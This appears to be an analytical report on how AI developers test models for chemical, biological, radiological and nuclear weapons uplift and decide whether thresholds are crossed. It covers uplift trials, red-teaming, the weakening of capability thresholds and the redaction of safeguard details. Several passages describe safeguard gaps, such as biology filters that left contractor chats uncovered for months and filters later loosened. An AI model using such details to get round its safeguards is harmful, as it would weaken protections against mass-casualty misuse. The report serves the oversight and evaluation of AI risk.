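The way participants used the models helps explain why the models helped so little. Participants had only four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, those who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task. On one of the harder tasks, the AI group asked for materials sooner but did not choose the right ones more often, because the models often gave wrong technical details. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker might use the models better, and Hong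 and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Other novices gained far more from the same generation of models when the work stayed on a computer. Gupta and colleagues list a 2026 study by Arora and colleagues in which 57 novices became 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Accuracy, plan grades and laboratory success are different measures, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. A threat model should treat planning and laboratory work as separate obstacles and estimate uplift for each, because a single figure from a written trial probably overstates how much closer a model brings a novice to a weapon.

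### Amazon's test of all four weapon types

Nearly all of these trials concerned biology, but in July 2026 Gupta and colleagues published one that used an unreleased Amazon model and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. They report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Participants had some basic knowledge of the relevant science but no completed degree in it, except in the nuclear part, which required no background.

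The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. The first wrote an attack plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The second only wrote a plan without the model, and the third wrote one with the model from the start. This design gives separate estimates of the model's effect on writing a plan and on improving one, which matters because an attacker may already have a plan. For at least one type of weapon, the two effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one of them would have been misleading.

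A panel of 67 specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Gupta and colleagues had set "threshold exceedance criteria" in advance, and would conclude that the model provided uplift only if the results met all of them. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant, be at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear in both writing and revising. Further criteria covered whether the model taught at an expert's level, whether it gave practical instructions, and whether the plans were likely enough to work.

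| Domain | Participants | Material uplift | Rated expert-level (mark: 10%) | Estimated chance of success (mark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) |

Only the radiological results met every criterion. The last column shows the specialists' estimates of whether the weapon, or in the nuclear case the stolen material, would reach its destination. These estimates are informed guesses, because the specialists never saw anyone carry out a plan.

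The marks in that column are odd because Gupta and colleagues took them from records of past plots. The mark is low where few real plots got as far as using a weapon. Radiological plots rarely did, so a rating of 23% easily passed the mark of 7%, though it would have failed in chemistry or biology. This has some logic, because a plan with a fair chance of success is a bigger change where almost nobody has succeeded before. But these ratings measure how good the assisted plans were, not how much the model improved them. The finding of material uplift is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing people with and without the model and does not depend on the historical marks.

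Even the radiological result is modest. Gupta and colleagues describe it as "slightly above" their threshold, and their discussion emphasises plans that people wrote from scratch. The result comes from one model and one assigned scenario, with six hours for a first plan and four for a revision. The model met the expert-level criterion in every domain, so that criterion did not distinguish between the domains.

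The trial matters most for deciding which weapons the threat models should cover. OpenAI had stopped tracking radiological weapons, and Anthropic had left them off its list of catastrophic risks. If Amazon had tested only biology, it would have examined the domain where its model caused the least concern and missed the one where it helped most. That difference between domains also counts against OpenAI's use of biological results as indicators for chemistry.

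Amazon's scenarios involved attacks intended to cause 100 casualties, so the trial doesn't refute the argument that radiological attacks are too small for OpenAI's main framework. But that argument is about severity, and a developer that relies on it can't also assume that its models provide no uplift. Anthropic at least had some evidence about its own models, because the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested them for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024, but Anthropic does not publish the results.

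After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model against the problem and updated its content filters. It then repeated the assessment and found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria, but it released no detailed scores from the retest. The retest shows that the safeguards worked under the test conditions, though the model may still have had the underlying ability.

### After the null results

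No developer seems to have loosened safeguards in response to a trial that found no significant uplift. The laboratory study appeared in February 2026. In its *Risk Report* that month, Anthropic kept the stronger protections on Claude Opus 4.6. In April it described its safeguards for Mythos Preview as at least as strong as those protections. In November, OpenAI still rated its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical risk.

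Developers have therefore acted on worrying results and not on reassuring ones. This imbalance is mostly justified for the trials so far, though a critic could object that a trial is pointless if only one outcome can change a decision. Loosening a threshold because of the laboratory study would have been moving the goalposts. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and by the time it came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models than most of those the participants had used.

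A null result could justify a looser standard if the trial used current models, trained people to use them and gave them months to do so, and had enough participants for the upper end of its interval for uplift to fall well below the threshold for concern. A developer that plans to learn from such a trial should announce beforehand what it would relax if the uplift turned out to be small. Otherwise outsiders will have trouble telling whether the evidence changed the developer's standard or was only an excuse for changing it.

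The clearest reduction in what developers test for was OpenAI's decision to stop tracking radiological weapons, which did not follow a null result. OpenAI cited no uplift trial, and it made the decision fifteen months before Amazon published its results.

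## From fixed lines to overall judgement

In February 2026, Anthropic changed how it turns the results of tests and trials into a verdict. Four months later, it had to judge Claude Mythos 5, its closest case up to then.

### The if-then rule and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, on what it called if-then commitments, which required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The policy described the nearer-term sets, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models. It later explained that it wanted the rule to put pressure on its own staff to build the safeguards, since they couldn't launch the model without them.

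A rule of this kind is easy to follow only if the company can tell whether its condition has been met. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, also covered uncertain cases by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it could show that the model had not.

Because of that burden of proof, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in the same month. The model's uplift trial result was just below the cutoff, too close for Anthropic to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

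The burden of proof can matter more than the evidence. Suppose assessors see a 30% chance that a model meets a threshold. If the company has to show that the model is below the threshold, 30% is far too much doubt, and the company applies the safeguards. If the company only asks which answer is more likely, it concludes that the model has not met the threshold.

Caution about Opus 4 was also practical for Anthropic. The company said afterwards that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it did not expect the same to be true of the higher levels.

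### Why Anthropic moved away from yes-or-no thresholds

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models had become too capable for quick tests to be informative. This left the company in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low or that it was high. Longer studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

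The ambiguity also undermined Anthropic's hope of using the thresholds to persuade governments and other companies. After Opus 4, it could tell them only that it was unsure, which was a weak case for binding rules for the whole industry.

Anthropic's other reason was that the stronger measures would be hard for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report it cited on protecting models from theft, the highest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It decided instead to promise less on its own and to publish the stronger measures as recommendations for the industry.

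GovAI points out that Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because a declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. Version 3.0 made a declaration much less burdensome, partly because it dropped the language that had implied a pause.

GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", mainly because without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. It became more favourable after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either paused or used an exception in the small print. Anthropic believed that pausing would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier, and using the exception would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI preferred an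 openly weaker promise to either option, though it noted that the new Risk Reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

If crossing a threshold has few consequences, a company has less reason to slant its verdict. This argument about incentives is persuasive, but outsiders then also have less reason to care about the verdict. According to the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the safeguards to keep the risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing".

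### What an overall assessment can absorb

An overall risk assessment has to combine the model's abilities with the number of attackers, their chances of success and the strength of the safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic made such an assessment for novel weapons using three probabilities, which Mowshowitz set out and criticised. Anthropic estimated that each potential attacker had a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt. Each attempt was given a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. Once such a weapon existed, the estimated chance of its being used within a decade was 5% to 20%.

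For one attacker, the low figures multiply to 1 in 200,000 and the high ones to 1 in 500. If there are ten such attackers, the total for a decade is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, the range Mowshowitz quotes. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, and he asks why the chance of success does not depend on how much the AI helps. It should, but a model that doubled every attacker's chance of success would only double the total, a small change within a range this wide. Readers could not tell from the word "low" that the risk had doubled.

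The wider assessment catches some things that a capability threshold would miss. The same Risk Report revealed that Anthropic's biological filters had not covered chats by outside contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access without these filters. Staff who reviewed the suspicious conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic changed its February risk rating from very low to low. Anthropic had been wrong about its own safeguards. The models were no more capable than it had thought in February, so no test of their biological capabilities would have revealed the error.

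### The case that Mythos 5 had crossed

The reworded CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace the scarce human expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic tested this most directly with a harmless exercise in plant science. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them among the world's leading experts on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists.

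Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that without AI the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days, or 72.5 on average. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the teams were about 36 times as fast. (If the graders were thinking of one person's working days, the factor is about 18, because each team had two people.)

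With six teams, luck could have produced this ranking. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The exercise is therefore poor evidence that generalists do better with Mythos 5. But CB-2 requires only that generalists no longer need the specialist, and this result would have been very unlikely if the specialists had kept a large advantage.

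A bigger weakness is that every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. Perhaps a good microbiologist using only published sources could have come close to the specialists on this particular problem. The 72.5-day estimate is also the graders' informed guess, and nobody tested the plans by growing plants.

Other results supported the same conclusion. Expert red-teamers described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. The chemical red-teamers rated its help at or near a specialist's level, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. Its performance also held up in the sequence-modelling task with misleading training data, where earlier models had shown poorer judgement.

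### The case that it had not

Anthropic named two weaknesses as the most disqualifying. The first was weak ideation. Mythos 5 reliably combined and extended published knowledge, but it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its designs tended to be needlessly complicated. When it went beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.

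The second was poor strategic judgement. The model usually accepted whatever framing the user gave it. It carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them, gave optimistic timelines that it withdrew when reviewers challenged them, and overlooked how small errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

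These are serious objections to the claim that Mythos 5 could replace a world-leading specialist. People hire such a specialist largely to be told when their plan won't work. A model that agrees with its users and helps them carry on could even slow a bad team down. The two-day plant exercise does not refute these objections, because judgement matters most over months, when early mistakes start to cost money.

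Anthropic gave a third reason for deciding in June 2026 that the model had not crossed the threshold. It could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Unlike the other two reasons, this is a gap in the evidence. It is not evidence about the model's ability either way, since an untested design may be useless or excellent. Under the rule that governed Opus 4, such a gap would have counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

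The June card uses both burdens of proof. Anthropic presumed that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but for CB-2 it weighed the evidence on both sides and decided which was stronger. If it had tried to rule out CB-2 instead, it very probably could not have done so.

### Reasons for discounting a high score

Besides the model's weaknesses, Anthropic relied on two general considerations. It has found, especially in software engineering, that AI models do worse in real work than on neat, measurable tasks, and it believes the same is true in biology, so it gave less weight to short exercises and impressive scores. It also found that getting a model's best scientific work takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often many attempts, and that performance falls quickly when the user guides the model badly.

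The eight-week laboratory trial supports the first consideration, because AI helped novices much less there than in computer-based tasks. But Anthropic did not say how much it discounted the results of short tests. A discount of unknown size can cancel any result, and because this one applies to all short tests, Anthropic could use it again for later models.

The second consideration is much weaker for CB-2 than for CB-1. A lone novice may well steer a model badly, but the well-resourced team that CB-2 describes can hire someone who is good at prompting, as Anthropic did for its own exercise. Anthropic also expected better prompting and software to fix some of the model's faults, including invented citations and a tendency to forget constraints in long sessions. Developers normally treat imperfect elicitation as a reason to think a model is more capable than its scores indicate, but Anthropic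 treated the difficulty of elicitation as a reason to think the danger was smaller.

It is hard to say what result would have forced the opposite verdict. Anthropic regards its automated tests for novel weapons as "necessary but insufficient", so no score on them could have forced it. The generalists had already beaten the specialists, but Anthropic discounted that result along with those of other short exercises. A flawless plan in the scenario trial would have been stronger evidence, but Anthropic could still have pointed out that nobody had checked whether the plan would work, which nobody should do.

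*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* traces this problem to the form of the threshold. A company needs evidence about the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. This favours a finding of "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the path has five steps, and that for each step the assessors are 80% confident that the model can supply the missing expertise. If their doubts about the steps are independent, their confidence in the whole path is:

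0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

They think the model is probably good enough at each step, but the right answer to the question as written is "probably not crossed". They would need about 87% confidence at each step to reach even 50% overall.

The essay proposes warning levels below CB-2, based on things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much a human has to correct. The company would announce in advance which result triggers which safeguard. The essay's author admits to lacking the expertise to define the levels, and developers could revise these lines as easily as the old ones. Still, a published trigger would have made the June verdict much easier to check. For example, Anthropic could have written beforehand that it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold if generalists matched specialists in exercises in three fields.

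### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but still did not release it to the public unchanged. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, the general version, new filters for advanced biological research. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model answers instead. Vetted users with a beneficial purpose can apply for access to the full biological abilities. Anthropic kept its security against theft at ASL-3.

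These filters are the best evidence against the most cynical reading of the verdict, that Anthropic wanted to avoid the burden of a threshold. A company with that motive would be unlikely to have taken on much of the burden voluntarily. The filters were a nuisance to paying customers, and Anthropic admitted at launch that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner. In his review of the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had "moved some goalposts" over Mythos 5 while also "imposing draconian classifiers on everything biological".

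But a voluntary safeguard is easier to remove than one that a policy requires. On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the aim was to reduce false alarms, and that the filters still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology. This looks like refinement, since Anthropic had said in June that the filters were too broad and that it would make them more precise. But the 85% figure does not show how many of the abandoned blocks had been mistakes, and Anthropic did not have to reconsider any threshold before making the change.

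So the safeguards are good evidence of Anthropic's motives in June, but weak evidence of whether its verdict was right. The August Risk Report still held, as The Next Web noted, that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the reworded threshold. If so, the filters depend on Anthropic continuing to think they are worthwhile.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September review

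Anthropic repeated the plant exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. This time there were two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and the specialists came out narrowly ahead. But the graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, while specialists remain modestly better at spotting technical problems.

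The reversal at the top of the ranking means little with so few teams. Together, the two exercises suggest that on this task a generalist with the model performs about as well as a specialist with it. That is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, though the task covers only one problem in plant science.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It described only modest gains over Mythos 5 and found the same two disqualifying weaknesses. The red-teamers rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of three chemistry experts thought the model was as good as Mythos 5, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic could easily turn this scale into a trigger, for instance by presuming that a model has crossed the threshold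 if its median rating reaches 3.5.

Instead it added two more disqualifying weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented the findings of published studies, and it was poorly calibrated on technical matters, giving estimates without hedging and laboratory plans that ignored the user's limits. Anthropic had noted similar faults in June without calling them disqualifying. The model was then inventing citations, and Anthropic expected better prompting to help. By September it had almost stopped inventing them, but Anthropic now counted the milder fault of misrepresenting real studies as a reason the model could not cross the threshold.

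Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Anyone can look up a citation and find that it does not exist, but it takes an expert to notice that a model has slightly misstated a real paper. The subtler error may therefore matter more when the question is whether a team can do without the expert. But if the list of disqualifying faults can grow after each round of tests, a company will always have one to cite. Anthropic also admitted that the red-teaming version, from which it had removed the safety training, probably showed these faults more strongly than the released model. This somewhat reduced its confidence in the verdict.

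Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence that month agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they objected to how much the conclusion depended on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the decisive evaluations, and only three rated the help with chemical weapons. One of those three gave a 0 and the other two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, so it is hard to know what the group as a whole found. Two or three more experts could have changed the findings considerably.

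The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the main sequence-modelling task. The human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of a million tokens (units of text), which cost about $50. The reviewers put the going rate for such scientists at $150 to $250 an hour, so the humans' time was worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens, although the model could also use a powerful processor. The reviewers themselves estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

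Equal spending is not obviously the right standard, since an attacker would care about what the model can do for any affordable sum. But Anthropic's own results suggest that the reviewers had a point. In another version of the task, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts by another model to learn from, and it improved on every measure. The earlier attempts may explain some of the improvement, so the graph of scores against budget that the reviewers asked for would be more informative. The reviewers also complained that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

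### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged that it fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it, which he described as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". The scores had risen, but Anthropic had decided they had not risen enough. "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold," he wrote.

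The system card passages he quotes show why such a number is hard to find in the current tests. Anthropic had replaced the crop problem with two new scenarios, so the figures are no longer comparable.

| Model | Who did best in the exercise | Estimated time without the model | Weaknesses Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Two generalist teams | 40 to 95 working days | New ideas, strategic judgement |
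| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Specialists, narrowly | None given | The same, plus use of literature and technical calibration |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | A specialist team, in one scenario | 15 working days | Judging what is new and what matters |

Fifteen days is far below the June average of 72.5, but the tasks were different, so the drop doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is only a fifth as useful as Mythos 5. A better comparison is with Claude Opus 5.5, for which the corresponding figure was 8.4 days. A company that wants to use time saved as a trigger has to keep at least one task the same from model to model, even after it has thought of better ones.

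Some of the November results are also reassuring. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although in 27 of 32 responses, participants in the two scenarios said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. People can find a model indispensable even when the plan it helps them produce would not work. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

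Mowshowitz expects that a model will make a sudden jump, or that someone will find a way to overcome the present models' weaknesses. He doubts that this method would catch either in advance. His doubt seems justified, because each verdict relies on a comparison with the last model, and a series of modest improvements gives no natural point to stop. Meanwhile, the safeguards have stayed in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biological safeguards on Fable 5.2 and a larger programme for organisations that want the full version for biomedical research.

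### OpenAI's precautions and the clauses about rivals

OpenAI has dealt with the same uncertainty by applying the label as a precaution, as it did with ChatGPT agent in 2025. Its Preparedness Framework then required the safeguards for High models. Anthropic did much the same for known weapons, but for novel ones it added safeguards without applying the label.

OpenAI's method constrains the company more, because it has to revise the classification or the framework before it can drop the safeguards. The disadvantage is that "High" can mean either that a model is dangerous or that OpenAI is unsure whether it is, so readers learn less from the label about what the model can do. That seems acceptable for a decision about safeguards, provided that the company states its reasons, as OpenAI did in that case.

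OpenAI has also acted on doubts about its top level, though for hacking rather than biology. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Opus 4 but did not use it for Mythos 5 and CB-2.

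Both companies' policies have also allowed safeguards to depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it confirms that the risk landscape has really changed, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

GovAI traced the longer history of Anthropic's version. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version of the policy also let it do so if any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Under version 3.0, instead of making strong promises that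 it can weaken if others do less, Anthropic makes weaker promises and adds to them if others do more or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Such clauses have a sensible rationale. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's unprotected model, one developer's filters annoy its customers and prevent very little. But the clauses also let the least careful developer set the level for everyone. If safeguards could be rated from 0 to 10 and one company released a dangerous model at 2, a rival at 8 could go down to 3 and still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the developer that wants to make the change also decides whether it has met the condition.

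A change under one of these clauses would leave the capability threshold unchanged. The model would be as dangerous as before, and the company could truthfully say so, but its response to that danger would be weaker. Someone who watches only the thresholds would miss the change, though this is less likely with OpenAI because it must announce such changes.

In November 2026 OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Like Anthropic's overall assessment, a safety case can cover safeguards as well as capabilities. But it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue that it is safe to go ahead and cannot simply point to a missing step on the way to a weapon. OpenAI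 could also answer Mowshowitz's question by stating in each case, before the tests begin, which results would defeat it.

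## Why stricter tests can mean less published detail

As tests improve, outsiders may see less of them. A developer can report a multiple-choice test in one line, with the score next to the pass mark. But in the tests behind the CB-2 verdicts on Anthropic's Mythos models, specialists spent days with a model on tasks close to the dangerous one, and Anthropic published only part of what they found.

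Anthropic's Risk Reports grew from about 100 pages in February 2026 to 186 in August, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But a long report can still lack the few facts needed to check a verdict.

### Results that could help an attacker

A developer can publish a score of 56% on virology questions without helping an attacker, but a weapons plan that specialists have written with a model and other specialists have criticised could help one. Anthropic's scenario trial with Mythos 5 produced five such plans. The company disclosed that all five teams had chosen the same class of agent and that every plan had critical gaps, but it did not name the class or describe the gaps. Describing the gaps would let sceptical readers judge how serious they were, but it would also show an attacker what to fix.

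*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, says developers should withhold, for example, detailed information on how to acquire a weapon, on critical parts of an attack, and on particular pathogens where it is not widely known. It also mentions attention hazards, where a publication points attackers towards a promising idea even if it contains no secrets.

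Anthropic could publish much more about its plant-science exercise, because the task was to protect a crop. It described the problem, the participants and how the teams ranked. A developer that wants to publish more can choose harmless tasks like this one, but they measure the danger it cares about less directly.

### What Anthropic redacted in February

The redactions in the Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026 mostly concern safeguards. Anthropic removed some details "for public safety considerations" from its account of how it vets users who are exempt from its filters and how it looks for weaknesses. It also redacted one of eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model, a whole section on safeguards, and an appendix, including its title. But it left the scores, human baselines and pass marks in the tables of biological test results.

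A reader who looks only for redactions will miss most of what is left out about the tests, because nothing marks the details a developer never wrote down, such as how many experts rated a model.

Anthropic listed how its safeguards had changed since May 2025, and one entry reads only "[Redacted]". This redaction matters especially to anyone following revisions, because they can't tell whether the change made the safeguards stronger or weaker. Anthropic could probably have said which without helping an attacker. It was not hiding every change that might look bad, since in the next entry it admitted that it now gave less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact.

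### Leaked questions and tests that partners own

Developers also keep questions secret so that they can reuse them. A published question can end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorise the answer. If a model can work out 50 of 100 answers and has memorised another 20, it scores 70. The inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but it also makes the test useless sooner.

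Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows how quickly multiple-choice tests of biological risk stop being useful. On most of the publicly described tests, models mostly scored below the human experts in early 2023 but later scored clearly above them. Leaked questions may explain part of the rise, but the models also got much better at biology.

The unpublished sequence-modelling tasks from Dyno Therapeutics avoid this problem, but outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the test. Dyno also scores the results, so readers have to trust both companies.

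A developer may not be free to publish a partner's test, and the partner has a good reason to withhold it so that it stays usable. But the partner can publish results itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains what the organisation's tests measure and compares the OpenAI model with experts with PhDs. On three of four knowledge tests, the model beat every model SecureBio had tested before.

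In another report, SecureBio disclosed that two older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests, but did better than the new model on the questions they answered. SecureBio also warned that human experts often answer only some of the questions. These details don't help an attacker, but readers need them to interpret the scores. Without the refusal rates, a capable model that declined most of the questions would look weak.

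### Expert opinions without the numbers

Expert judgement is harder to summarise than a score, so some of the detail gets lost. In a chemistry trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model's help "clustered at moderate" and that it gave significant uplift over the control group. It published no average for either group, though all ten ratings would have fitted on one line. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the comparison.

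The June system card for Mythos 5 also gives the number of participants in each trial but not the size of the red-team panels. Anthropic wrote that two biology experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Two such ratings would be a strong result from a panel of three but a weak one from a panel of twenty. In September, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had to work out from the public record how many experts took part in the decisive tests, and could say only that it "may" have been fewer than ten.

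### When the verdict is "less load-bearing"

Anthropic also publishes less when it thinks the verdict matters less. If a model already has the safeguards to keep the risk low, Anthropic "may go into less detail" on whether the model has crossed a threshold. The May card for Opus 4.8 and the June card for Mythos 5 both include this passage, which describes such verdicts as "less load-bearing".

The reasoning is fair, within limits. If a model will have the same filters either way, specialists' time is better spent on something other than determining whether it needs them. Anthropic said in May that it had focused on improving its tests for CB-2 instead of those for CB-1. In June it covered the change in risk from known weapons in a single sentence, saying that its analysis was very similar to February's.

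Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the system cards for general readers, shows how brief the published account of these tests can become. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, Anthropic ran only automated tests and reported that the model scored "about the same as or higher than" one older model on four of them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the summary gives political even-handedness as 97.9% but describes the weapons tests only in words. This omission is fairly minor, since the numbers belong in the full system cards.

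A more serious problem is that Anthropic's case then depends on its safeguards, which it redacts most. Readers learn less about what a model can do because the safeguards are strong, and less about the safeguards because the details might help someone get past them. Each reason makes sense separately, but together they leave outsiders with little to check. Anthropic's biological filters did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, which shows that safeguards can fail without the company noticing.

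Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict some dual-use biology research, while the other two have only the narrower set used for Opus 5. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that the smaller models are "well below" Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons. In effect, there is a third threshold somewhere between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but Anthropic hasn't published its wording or a pass mark. If the CB-1 verdict no longer matters much, Anthropic should use the space it saves there to describe this comparison in more detail.

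### The longer explanation for Mythos 5

Anthropic published more than usual about Mythos 5 and CB-2, because the decision was close and it rated the risk "higher than for any previous model". It described the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, the weaknesses that led it to decide that it hadn't, and its reasons for discounting short tests. It also gave the size of the trials, the human baseline for the main automated test, and the model's time and computing limits.

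An outsider can use this material to argue that Anthropic reached the wrong verdict, and Anthropic didn't have to include a recipe to make that possible. The tests for Mythos 5 were also closer to the real danger than the automated tests for Opus 4.8 less than two weeks earlier. A developer with hazardous results can therefore still explain its reasoning in detail. How much it explains depends largely on whether it thinks it owes readers an explanation.

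### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, and reviewers can give a report full, half or no credit on each.

The first group covers how the test relates to the threat. A developer should state which attacker and which ability the test is about, what score would count as evidence of danger or safety, and whether it chose that score before running the test. It should also print one sample question with an answer. The second group covers how the test works, including the number of questions and who or what graded the answers. If people graded them, the developer should state their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed.

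The other groups cover elicitation, the model's results and their uncertainty, the human baseline, and the conclusion. For the conclusion, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say what evidence would have changed their minds, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements over what the results meant.

The standard lets developers withhold sensitive content in two ways. In a sample question, a developer can black out the pathogen's name and most of the answer, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. It can also leave out other dangerous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The review is confidential, but readers at least know that someone outside the developer has seen the details.

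By design, STREAM judges only how well a developer reports a test, and it counts only information in a single document. A bad test can therefore get full marks if the developer describes it honestly. When Anthropic refers readers to "prior System Cards" for the details of its older virology tests, as it did in May and June, those details would not count.

More importantly, version 1 of the standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift trials, but the standard does not score uplift trials or red teaming. As developers rely more on these tests, which involve people, the standard covers a smaller share of the decisive evidence.

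### How the 2025 reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their scores to the companies for comment.

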